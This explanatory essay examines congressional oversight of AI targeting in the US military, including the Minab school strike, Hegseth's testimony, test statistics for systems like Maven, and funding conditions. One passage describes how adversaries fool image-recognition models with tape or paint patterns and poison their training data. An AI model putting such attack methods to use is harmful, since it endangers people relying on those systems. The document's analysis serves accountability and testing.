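Democrats in both chambers wrote to Secretary Hegseth. On March 11, senators demanded that he quickly release the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, according to States Newsroom's *Dems demand swift Pentagon investigation into deadly air strike on girls' school* (2026). A letter on Senator Peters's website (2026) linked the civilian deaths to the reported use of AI to "select and prioritize targets". On March 12, 120 House Democrats asked for the findings and how extensively AI was used, if at all. On March 16, Representative Hillary Scholten's office announced another letter, about how the military identifies its targets, in *Rep. Scholten Demands Immediate Answers from Secretary Hegseth on U.S. Military Strikes* (2026).

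Representatives Jacobs, Ansari and Crow asked the most specific questions. They asked whether the military had used AI, "including the use of Maven Smart System", to identify a school as a target, and if so, whether a person had verified that the target was accurate. These are good questions because they concern a specific system, place and past event, so someone with access to the strike's records could answer them.

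Officials could still answer yes to the letter's questions and mislead Congress. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, believes that old information led Maven to the school, according to a summary of his argument in Small Wars Journal. The site was part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and Baker says nobody updated the database. Someone who checked the target against that database would have "verified" it and still been wrong. Lawmakers could also have asked in the letter how recent the information about the building was that the person approving the strike had seen.

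Baker's account is an argument, not a finding of the investigation. CNN reported in May that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. An outdated target list could have led to the missile strike on the school without any AI, although faster software leaves people less time to notice that an entry is ten years old.

Other members raised cuts to civilian-harm staff, who are among the people most likely to question a building that software has put on a target list. In an April letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), senators cited reports that Hegseth had cut these staff at the combat commands by more than 90 percent before the war. Central Command's team had reportedly gone from ten people to one full-time employee, and civilian-harm specialists no longer sat on the special operations teams that develop targets.

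### Hegseth's testimony on April 30

Hegseth's first public appearance before the Senate Armed Services Committee in nearly a year was officially about a $1.5 trillion budget request, but senators also had two months of war to ask about. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, complained that she had not yet heard Hegseth rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions, but went on to ask why he was fighting a war that the public opposed. Near the end of her time, she asked several questions at once, including why he had cut the civilian-harm staff by 90 percent. Hegseth replied that no military works harder to protect civilians. She repeated the question about the cuts, and the chairman, Roger Wicker, moved on to the next senator and promised further rounds. Only two senators took a second turn, and neither asked about the cuts.

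Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, then asked whether the department still had the resources to avoid hitting civilians. Hegseth said it had "every resource necessary". Although Rounds had not mentioned AI, Hegseth added that the idea of AI working without a human in the loop was "a classic Anthropic talking point".

Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked whether there would always be a human in the loop when the military uses AI for lethal targeting decisions. Hegseth first compared Anthropic's limits to Boeing selling the military airplanes and then telling it whom to shoot at. The comparison is a reasonable argument against letting a supplier write the rules, but it leaves open what the rules are. Rosen asked again, and Hegseth said, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." When Wicker suggested that the answer was yes, Hegseth replied, "The answer is we follow the law,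 absolutely." Rosen said this wasn't enough, and Hegseth then told her, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

That last sentence is his clearest statement on the subject, but it describes only the present, and Rosen had asked about "always". Following the law would not guarantee human approval either, since neither Directive 3000.09 nor any general statute requires a person to approve each strike. President Trump had gone further earlier that month, telling *Time* that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). The exchange with Rosen fills just over three of the transcript's 145 pages, and nobody asked in public how often Maven was wrong.

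Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether there would be a report on the school. Hegseth said that a general from outside the chain of command was reviewing the case, but said he had no estimate of when the review would end. PBS's *Hegseth and Caine face 2nd day of questioning on defense budget* reports that he had faced the same question the day before, at a nearly six-hour House hearing, and had also said then that the matter was under investigation.

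Senator Jeanne Shaheen had more success asking about $400 million in aid for Ukraine, where she could point to two conflicting statements. The Pentagon had stated in a notice that the European command coordinated on the spending plan in March, but the head of that command had told the same committee on April 16 that nobody had yet asked him to review a plan. Caine said he would find out by the end of the day, and the Pentagon's acting comptroller took her question about a legal opinion for the record. Rosen had no Pentagon figures or earlier testimony on AI to challenge what Hegseth said.

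Two weeks later, House members had evidence on civilian harm from an audit rather than a witness. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department began shutting down its civilian-harm program even though the law required it to keep one. Members questioned the Army's secretary and its acting chief of staff about this at a hearing on May 15, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Warren and Representative Crow followed up with a letter to Hegseth, citing the inspector general's finding that dedicated staff had left their positions across the department. The finding is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's assurance to Rounds.

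### The September 16 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for its September 16 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none from the Defense Department. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

The commission that hosted the hearing is a bipartisan House body that promotes human rights. It can't write legislation, and the House hasn't given it subpoena power.

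The co-chairs, Democrat James McGovern and Republican Chris Smith, asked the witnesses about trends in military AI, gaps in the rules and what policymakers could do. They also entered documents into the record, including an August *New York Times* report about a fully AI-guided drone that killed three Ukrainians. The testimony Oliverio reported was informed criticism, but no official was there to confirm or dispute claims about how the Pentagon's own reviewers work. The testimony was most useful as preparation for a committee that can summon such an official.

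### Questions that records can answer

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on November 2, sets out what members should ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Over the previous year, members had asked mostly about these subjects when questioning officials on military AI, but had learned few specifics. Much of the problem was how they phrased their questions. Any official will say yes when asked "Do you take care to protect civilians?", but if members ask what a log or a test report contains, somebody can later check the answer.

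For a targeting system, at least four kinds of record matter. Test reports should give error rates and describe the test conditions, since a model that recognizes tanks in a clear desert may fail in a cloudy city. Software logs can show how long a reviewer had a proposed target open before approving it, and which proposals reviewers rejected or changed. For some models, nobody can reliably answer the question "Why did the system choose this target?"

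It also helps to ask officials what happened at a particular step in planning a strike, because this leaves them less room to hide behind jargon. POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* recommends working through the Joint Targeting Cycle, the military's published sequence for planning strikes, which begins with the commander's objectives and guidance.

Rosen's question could be rewritten along these lines. She asked whether there would always be a human in the loop. A stronger version would be:

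> Between February 28 and April 8, how many targets in Iran did Maven propose or rank? How many of those did reviewers reject or change? How long did reviewers have each proposal open before approving it, at the median and for the fastest tenth? Which logs do these figures come from, and if they are classified, on what date will this committee receive them?

The dates match a period for which the Pentagon has already published a total. By Kelly's account of its statements, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by April 8, or about 325 a day. The fastest tenth matters because the median can look acceptable even if a thousand approvals took only a few seconds each. The last part keeps officials from ending the conversation by saying the information is classified. If the department replied that it doesn't keep such logs, the committee would learn that the department can't check its own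 assurance.

If reviewers overrode 1 percent of proposals, the software may have been very good, or the reviewers may have been approving proposals without checking them carefully. A committee would need to know how many of the proposals were wrong to tell which. A question this long also takes up much of a member's five minutes, so the member would do better to send it in writing a week ahead and use the hearing to ask about the reply.

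### Whether hearings change what officials do

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the standard terms for two kinds of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress routinely inspects agencies to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, it responds to complaints from citizens, interest groups or the press. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on conduct that bothers nobody, while answering a complaint earns a voter's gratitude. They based this argument on members' incentives, not on measurements. Joel Aberbach later counted committee meetings and hearings in *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) and found that the share of meeting and hearing days devoted to oversight rose from about 8 percent in the first half of 1961 to about 25 percent in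 the first half of 1983. Congress was evidently doing more oversight than its reputation suggested, although some of those hearings were themselves responses to alarms.

Fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress waits for others to report problems, is poorly suited to military AI. The people most hurt by a targeting error are foreigners, who have no vote and no member of Congress to call. A destroyed school makes the news, but a truck destroyed in the desert because software mislabeled it probably won't. Anthropic raised an alarm of sorts in February, and it lost its contract. Error rates come to light only if somebody looks for them, which requires patrols, meaning checks that don't wait for a complaint.

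Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler have done the most thorough work on whether investigations have any effect. For *Investigating the President* (2016), they collected data on nearly 13,000 days of investigative hearings held between 1898 and 2014. Using monthly approval ratings from 1953 to 2006, they estimated that 20 additional days of hearings in a month lowered the president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points. Because scandals can cause both hearings and bad ratings, they also ran a survey experiment, in which an accusation did more damage when it came from a congressional committee than when it had no link to Congress. They argue that presidents sometimes change course to stop or avoid such losses.

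Twenty days in a month is far more scrutiny than a few minutes about AI in a budget hearing, however, and the study concerns allegations of misconduct, which attract more attention than the review time for a target list. Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) is closer to the everyday case. It compared agency failings that drew oversight hearings with failings that did not, and found that those that drew hearings were less likely to recur. Committees may hold hearings on the problems that are easiest to fix, which would make hearings look more effective than they are. Still, the finding is some reason to think that a hearing on a specific, documented failing can help even if it doesn't lower anyone's approval rating.

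### Party, expertise and secrecy

Party loyalty limits how often such hearings happen. Kriner and Schickler found that the House investigates far more when the other party holds the White House, and that the pattern is weaker in the Senate. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2026, and the letters about Minab came from Democrats, who could not issue subpoenas. Still, the New York Times (2026) noted that Wicker, a Republican, urged Hegseth at one point to answer his colleagues' questions. Wicker also tried to turn the answer to Rosen into a plain yes. But he called no separate public hearing on AI targeting that spring.

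Members also need help knowing what to ask. The Office of Technology Assessment explained technical subjects to members until Congress closed it in 1995. The GAO has since taken on some of that work. But a member with five minutes to ask about a $1.5 trillion budget depends on a few aides with the right security clearance. Without them, it is hard to notice when an official talks about "the law of armed conflict" without answering the question.

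Officials can fairly reply to much of this that they say more in private. Hegseth told Gillibrand that the closed session had been a "very different discussion" from the one on camera. Some of the most useful figures should stay secret, since an enemy who knew which vehicles Maven tends to miss would use more of them. Members also have less reason to make speeches in closed sessions.

A private briefing probably teaches members more than a public hearing does, but it gives them little they can use to persuade voters or to hold an official to an earlier statement. Senator Tim Kaine, for example, told the April hearing that he had read the classified legal opinion and targeting criteria for the boat strikes, along with the files on roughly the first 46 attacks. He saw "a profound mismatch" between what was happening and the opinion's assumptions, but he couldn't say what it was and could only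 urge other senators to read the same files. For AI targeting, a committee could hear the error rates in a closed session with a transcript and ask in public who must review a target, what they must check, and what happens when they don't.

### The House of Lords inquiry

Britain's House of Lords instead appointed a committee in 2023 solely to study AI in weapon systems. Its members had most of a year to learn the field and didn't have to divide their questions between AI and other defense topics, such as barracks and shipbuilding. The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, came out that December. It recommended, among other things, that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control over them, and lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command.

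By custom, the British government answers such reports in writing, one recommendation at a time, and it did so in February 2024. It said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that people would keep control of its nuclear weapons. It refused to adopt a definition, arguing that one could be unhelpful during international talks. The Lords could not force the government to change its mind, just as Rosen could not force Hegseth to say "always". But they received a written refusal with reasons, and they debated it that April.

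## How a targeting system's accuracy is measured

A committee might learn very little about Maven from a single accuracy figure, such as 95 percent. In statistics, accuracy is the share of all a system's classifications that are correct, and a system can be 95 percent accurate even when most of the objects it flags as targets are something else. The score also depends on what the testers showed the system, in what conditions and how many times.

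### Four measures of one system

Suppose a drone's cameras record 10,000 objects in a stretch of desert, and 200 of them are missile launchers. The other 9,800 are trucks, sheds, water tanks and so on. The software flags 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 180 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 200 |
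| Other objects | 490 (false positives, FP) | 9,310 (true negatives, TN) | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Four common measures come from these counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all objects classified correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 9,490 / 10,000 = 94.9% |
| Precision | Share of flagged objects that are launchers | TP / (TP + FP) | 180 / 670 = 27% |
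| Recall | Share of launchers flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of other objects flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 490 / 9,800 = 5% |

A contractor could truthfully advertise this software as 95 percent accurate, although nearly three out of four of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would find no launchers but would be 98 percent accurate, because 9,800 of the 10,000 objects aren't launchers.

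Precision depends heavily on how common the targets are. If half of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same software, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of 95 percent. If only 20 were launchers, its precision would be 3.5 percent. Testers have good reason to use images with plenty of launchers, since they need launchers to measure recall, but the software's precision in such a test will be far higher than in a desert where launchers are rare. To reach 90 percent precision in the original example, the software would need a false positive rate of about 0.2 percent instead of 5 percent.

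Detection software usually gives each object a score and flags those above a cutoff that someone has chosen. A higher cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more real launchers. In the example, it might lower recall to 60 percent and the false positive rate to 0.5 percent. Precision would rise to 71 percent, but 80 launchers would go unflagged. A unit trying to protect its base from those launchers might prefer the lower cutoff, while a commander planning strikes in a city should prefer the higher one. Congress would therefore need both precision and recall, measured at the cutoff the military uses in operations.

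Analysts are supposed to review the flags, so a false flag does not necessarily lead to a wrong strike. If they rejected 95 percent of the false flags and kept 95 percent of the true ones, about 171 launchers and 25 other objects would remain on the list. Precision would rise from 27 percent to about 87 percent, but about one target in eight would still be wrong. This calculation assumes that the analysts check each flag instead of deferring to the software, and that the objects that fool the software don't also tend to fool the analysts, as a good decoy might.

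### How many trials a threshold needs

Software that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have an error rate of almost 3 percent. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show at 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs enough trials that software with an error rate of exactly 1 percent would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

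0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. This is a harsh standard, since even software with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would fail the test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure would cut that to about 8 percent of the time but raise the number of trials to 473.

Comparing software with people takes more work. Suppose the software is right 80 percent of the time and trained analysts are right 84 percent of the time. A tester might want an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap in either direction when there is none. The usual formula for the number of trials in each group is:

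*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.80)² ≈ 1,440

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. With only 100 trials per group, the tester would detect the gap about 11 percent of the time. If a contractor only has to show "no significant difference" from human analysts, the easiest way to pass is therefore to run a small test. A better rule would require the contractor to show that the software is at most a stated margin less accurate than the analysts.

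Testers need fewer images if they give the software and the analysts the same ones, because only the images on which the two disagree help show whether one is more accurate. If they disagreed on 12 percent of the images, about 590 would be enough.

All of these figures assume independent trials. Three hundred frames from a video of one parked truck are closer to one trial than to 300. Images that developers used to train the model don't count, because a model can do well on those without being able to recognize anything new.

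The figures also apply to only one set of conditions at a time. A test covering four kinds of terrain, in summer and winter, with and without decoys, has 16 combinations, so 299 perfect trials in each would require 4,784 trials in total. If testers pooled the results, they could meet the 299-trial standard with 290 perfect trials in clear desert and nine in snow, but nine perfect trials rule out only error rates above about 28 percent in snow.

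Real targets may be the hardest part of a test to supply. If the standard limits how many launchers the software may miss, each of the 299 trials needs a launcher. If launchers make up 2 percent of the objects in ordinary footage, testers would have to label about 15,000 objects to find that many. They can stage targets instead, but this makes the test somewhat less realistic. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Pentagon office in charge of testing during development, describes the methods and tools needed to test AI-enabled systems as "still emerging".

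### The published figures

Only a few accuracy figures for US targeting software are public, and all are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that, a week after combat trials began, the project's algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy.

Analysts who used the early software in Somalia were less impressed, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It was also "picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using it. They returned to it after the project sent someone who understood their work to help them adjust it. Later it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.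 Software with an 80 percent score could do all of this, since accuracy on labeled objects may reflect little about false alarms or flicker.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force experiment with a target-recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well in ideal conditions. When the testers changed the sensor and the viewing angle, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent.

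The best-known comparison of a targeting system with people involves Maven. According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped to 30 percent in snow. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) also gives 60 percent for tanks, but specifies good weather. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article, traces the numbers to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, but gives 60 percent for objects overall and less than 30 percent for bad weather or poor visibility in general.

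These numbers are hard to interpret even if they are all correct. "Correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time" sounds like recall, the share of actual tanks that Maven identified, which doesn't count how often Maven labeled something else a tank. It could also mean precision, the share of objects Maven labeled as tanks that were tanks. None of the three accounts gives the number of images. They also don't report how well the analysts did in snow, so Maven's disadvantage there could have been larger or smaller than in good weather. The 24-point gap could well be real, because detecting a gap that large takes only about 50 trials per group.

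Image-recognition models have improved a great deal since then, and Maven may be much better in late 2026, but no later accuracy figure for it appears to be public. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), gave a speech with many numbers about Maven, mostly on its users and speed. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He also said the best way to measure the year was by "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process images. By that measure, the models' delay had improved by 80 percent, but a faster model is not necessarily more accurate.

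Whitworth also announced that the agency had accredited two AI models, one of them used in Maven. Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* quotes him defining accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a program's model development and test procedures. Accreditation gives some reassurance that the developers tested the model properly, but a committee would still have to ask what the tests found.

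Results in war can at best partly make up for the lack of test data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. It found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so nobody outside can compare those strikes with the rest. A rise in harm after December 2017 could reflect the software, a larger campaign, looser rules or some mix of these. The investigation is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer than for the claim that it made them more dangerous.

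### Why performance falls in new conditions

Developers train an image-recognition model by showing it labeled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. Because they don't give it a definition of a tank, it can rely on any pattern that separates tanks from everything else in those pictures, including the shape of a shadow or the color of the ground around the vehicle. A pattern learned from pictures of the desert can fail in snow, which can hide the tank's outline and change the background. Statisticians call such a change "distribution shift". A policy paper from ARI, an AI policy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which wouldn't perform well on landscapes in Russia or Germany.

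In 2022, Maven's image-recognition component proved of little use when the military tried to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine. According to ARI, it had learned mostly from Afghanistan and the Middle East. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said the software wasn't adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, after which the software began to detect objects.

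Developers can recover lost performance by retraining, sometimes quickly. But retraining produces a new model, and the old model's test results don't automatically apply to it. A change that helps the model recognize tanks in snow can make it worse at recognizing trucks in sand. Testers would need to rerun at least part of the old test along with the new one, and they can hardly finish thousands of trials overnight during a war.

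The program in Simpson's example had trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that this brittleness comes from training data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. A company building self-driving cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians, but the Air Force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Researchers therefore increasingly make artificial images from the real ones they have, which help only as much as they resemble what the sensors will record.

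Simpson considered the program's false confidence worse than its low accuracy. A confidence score is "calibrated" if it matches how often the program is right, so that about 90 of every 100 objects scored at 90 percent are labeled correctly. Simpson put the figure for this program closer to 25. Analysts who are short of time will look hardest at the low scores, so they are more likely to miss errors that have high scores. Testers can measure calibration in the same trials they use to measure accuracy, but good calibration in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another.

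An enemy can also create new conditions on purpose. ARI cites research in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign caused a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. An enemy with access to the training data could plant mislabeled examples in it. Ordinary sampling statistics offer little protection against such attacks. If a certain paint pattern defeats the software but only one vehicle in a thousand has it, the weakness will barely affect the accuracy measured on randomly chosen vehicles. An enemy who discovers the weakness may then paint the pattern on every vehicle.

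### What the tests leave out

Testing whether software can recognize a truck doesn't establish whether anyone should attack it. In October 2019, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. Shabibi recounts that the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the attack was a mistake, but a vehicle-detection test would still count Maven's output as a true positive.

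The strike on the school in Minab points to a similar gap. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which even a perfect image-recognition score would not have brought up to date. The US military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether Central Command used this procedure before the strikes on Iran.

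Several steps have to go right, so the overall result can be poor even when each step scores decently. Suppose the software labels an object correctly 95 percent of the time, the military correctly judges whom it belongs to 90 percent of the time, and the information is still current 95 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, all three steps go right only 81 percent of the time.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize aid workers or the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, emblems that mark people and buildings protected by international law. The article infers from this that the emblems are missing from the training data or treated as background, and that testers don't check for them. That's plausible, though the data are secret. An algorithm could also mistake aid groups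 for armed forces, since both travel in convoys, use armored vehicles and keep supplies in guarded compounds.

The article proposes a pass/fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. The test director's office could run this test without solving any deep technical problem. The test would still make sense if enemies painted red crosses on their own trucks, which is illegal but has happened, because analysts could examine those cases themselves.

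A wider test would include ordinary civilian life. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after the military mistook water jugs he had loaded into his car for explosives. There is no public evidence that an algorithm chose the car, but software trained to look for car bombs could make the same mistake. Testers would have to include many people loading harmless things into cars and count how often the software flags them. No number of trials on a range with only military vehicles would measure that error rate. One of the Senate bills introduced in 2026 would require tests to include a realistic civilian presence.

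### Rankings and battle plans

Testers can usually find out whether a photograph contains a launcher. But Maven's large language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action, said Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the NGA, according to CSIS. There is often no agreed right answer to compare such output with. One experienced officer might attack a radar first to protect aircraft, while another might attack a bridge first to delay a column of tanks. Which choice is better depends on the commander's goal and what the enemy does next, and even after the war nobody will know how the other choice would have turned out.

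Testers can still check parts of the output, such as whether a plan sends an aircraft farther than its fuel allows or a summary cites a report that doesn't exist. They can also have a model rank the same targets twice, with the list in a different order each time, and see whether the ranking changes. But a plan can pass all these checks and still be a bad one.

Comparing the model with experts also has limits. If two officers choose the same top target in 70 of 100 scenarios, a model that agrees with one of them in 70 scenarios scores as well as the other officer. The 30 disagreements could all be reasonable differences of opinion, or the model could have chosen a hospital as the target in one of them. The score would be the same in both cases, so someone has to review the disagreements.

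The Air Force tried grading plans in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather. Developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and he expected better results with more time.

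The third experiment went better. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official Air Force account, reports that the best AI tools produced plans that were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent for people, who took around 19 minutes. This is the strongest published result in favor of AI in military planning, and it casts doubt on the assumption that human planning is a safe standard to measure against.

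It also compares the best machine result with ordinary human performance. Seven teams took part. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85 percent and each wrote 30 plans, the top score would average about 93 percent through luck alone. That effect is much too small to explain a lead of 49 points, but it could make the winner look better than it is. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that "at least one" of the tools made fewer errors than the people did, which leaves open how the others performed. Henley's account omits the number of plans, who graded them and whether the graders knew which ones came from a machine. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organizers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Claude had mentioned weather when describing the errors in the previous experiment.

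### Wrong strikes at higher volume

The expected number of wrong strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the share that are wrong. If that share stays the same and the military strikes ten times as many targets, it will make ten times as many mistakes. The true error rate in Iran isn't public, but with more than 13,000 targets struck, each percentage point of error would mean at least 130 wrong strikes.

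The software can support a much faster pace than US forces averaged in Iran. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterward. Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 99 percent of 1,000 decisions were correct, ten an hour would be wrong, with some leading to strikes on the wrong object and others dismissing real targets.

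Requiring a targeting system to match human accuracy does not limit the number of wrong strikes, because the system may also increase the number of targets approved. Suppose people working without AI approve 100 targets a day and 5 percent are wrong, resulting in five wrong strikes. If AI raises approvals to 1,000 a day, the same error rate produces 50. To keep the number at five, the software and its reviewers together would need an error rate of 0.5 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 0.5 percent would take 598 trials without an error.

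At a given error rate, faster targeting produces more mistakes in total only if commanders strike more targets. Supporters of the software could fairly point out that striking a fixed list of 5,000 targets in five days instead of fifty produces the same number of mistakes and might end the war sooner. But commanders may not stop at the end of the list, because Maven also finds new targets, and a command that can strike 1,000 a day has less reason to leave the doubtful ones alone.

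The error rate may also rise, because people have less time to check each target. In the launcher example, analysts caught 95 percent of the 490 false flags and let about 25 through. With ten times as many objects and the same catch rate, they would let 245 through. If having less time also lowered their catch rate to 80 percent, they would let 980 through, 40 times the original number, even though the software's error rate had not changed.

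## How Congress attaches conditions to military money

A congressional committee can withhold part of Maven's funding until someone tests the system, which the committee can't do itself. This gives officials an incentive to provide the error rates they didn't offer in hearings. The strength of that incentive depends on how the condition is worded and whether the program can get the money elsewhere.

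### The legal basis

Congress's authority comes from the Appropriations Clause, the part of the Constitution that forbids spending without an appropriation. Congress can attach terms to an appropriation as long as the terms don't violate another part of the Constitution.

Two statutes apply the Appropriations Clause to everyday spending. The purpose statute, which dates from 1809, requires agencies to spend each appropriation only on what Congress provided it for. The Pentagon couldn't buy trucks with money for targeting software, even if it needed trucks more. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit or spend more than Congress has made available, or to commit money before Congress provides it. An official "obligates" money by legally committing it, usually by signing a contract, and the government pays later. Most conditions apply to obligations, because the government generally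 has to pay once it has signed a contract.

An official who breaks the Antideficiency Act can lose their job, and one who does so knowingly and willfully can go to prison for up to two years, though it appears nobody ever has. In practice, the main deterrent is that the agency must report each violation to the president and Congress and name the officials responsible.

### The forms a condition can take

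The table lists the main forms from strongest to weakest.

| Form | Who decides whether the department has complied | What happens if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to a budget line | Congress, when it passes the law | The program shrinks, stops or needs other lawful funding |
| "None of the funds may be used" | The department's lawyers, though the GAO can disagree | Spending the money breaks the law |
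| Withheld percentage | The official whom the law names | The withheld share stays locked and eventually expires |
| Spending plan | The committees that receive it, though delivery usually satisfies the law | Money stays locked, if the law makes it depend on the plan |
| Committee report language | The committee that wrote it | No legal penalty, but the committee may cut next year's money |

A cut is the strongest form of condition because it leaves the department nothing to certify. For fiscal year 2027, House appropriators proposed $3.2 billion less than the Pentagon had requested for selected weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that Senate appropriators proposed a deeper cut to a planned missile defense system. Congress can also take back money already provided.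 The draft 2027 defense appropriations bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would cancel $142.8 million from the previous year's defense-wide research money.

However, budget cuts are a poor way to correct inaccurate software, because a program manager who loses a quarter of the budget may keep the contractor and drop the testing.

A "none of the funds" clause forbids one use of a program's money without affecting the rest of the program. If the clause covers only funds "in this Act", officials can still use unspent money from earlier years. The House draft closes that gap for some contracts by covering money from "this fiscal year or any prior fiscal year". Many of these clauses also contain a waiver, which can leave the decision to the department being restricted. For example, the draft forbids the Pentagon to buy a foreign-made supercomputer unless the defense secretary certifies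 that national security requires one that American manufacturers can't supply.

The Pentagon broke such a clause in 2014, when the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, a captured soldier. That year's appropriations act barred spending on such transfers unless the Pentagon gave Congress 30 days' notice, and it had not done so. The GAO concluded that the department had also violated the Antideficiency Act by spending about $988,000 without legal authority. The Pentagon maintained that the exchange was lawful, and prosecutors charged nobody.

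Budget staff call a withheld share of a program's money a "fence". Its strength depends mostly on what officials must do to release the money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a stopgap bill that House leaders drafted in December, would release some Energy Department money once officials give the appropriations committees three days' notice, which takes only a letter. A certificate is harder to produce because an official must sign a statement of fact that somebody can later check. A certificate from the test director should also carry more weight than one from the defense secretary, who is responsible for fielding weapons quickly.

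Congress can instead withhold money that Pentagon leaders themselves would miss. The 2026 NDAA held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until Congress received, among other things, unedited video of the boat strikes. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists more such limits in the Senate's draft of the 2027 act, including one that would restrict travel funds until the defense secretary reports on progress with the Pentagon's preferred route for buying software. These limits take no money from the program, but they work better for getting overdue reports than for fixing inaccurate software, because a secretary cannot do that by signing a document.

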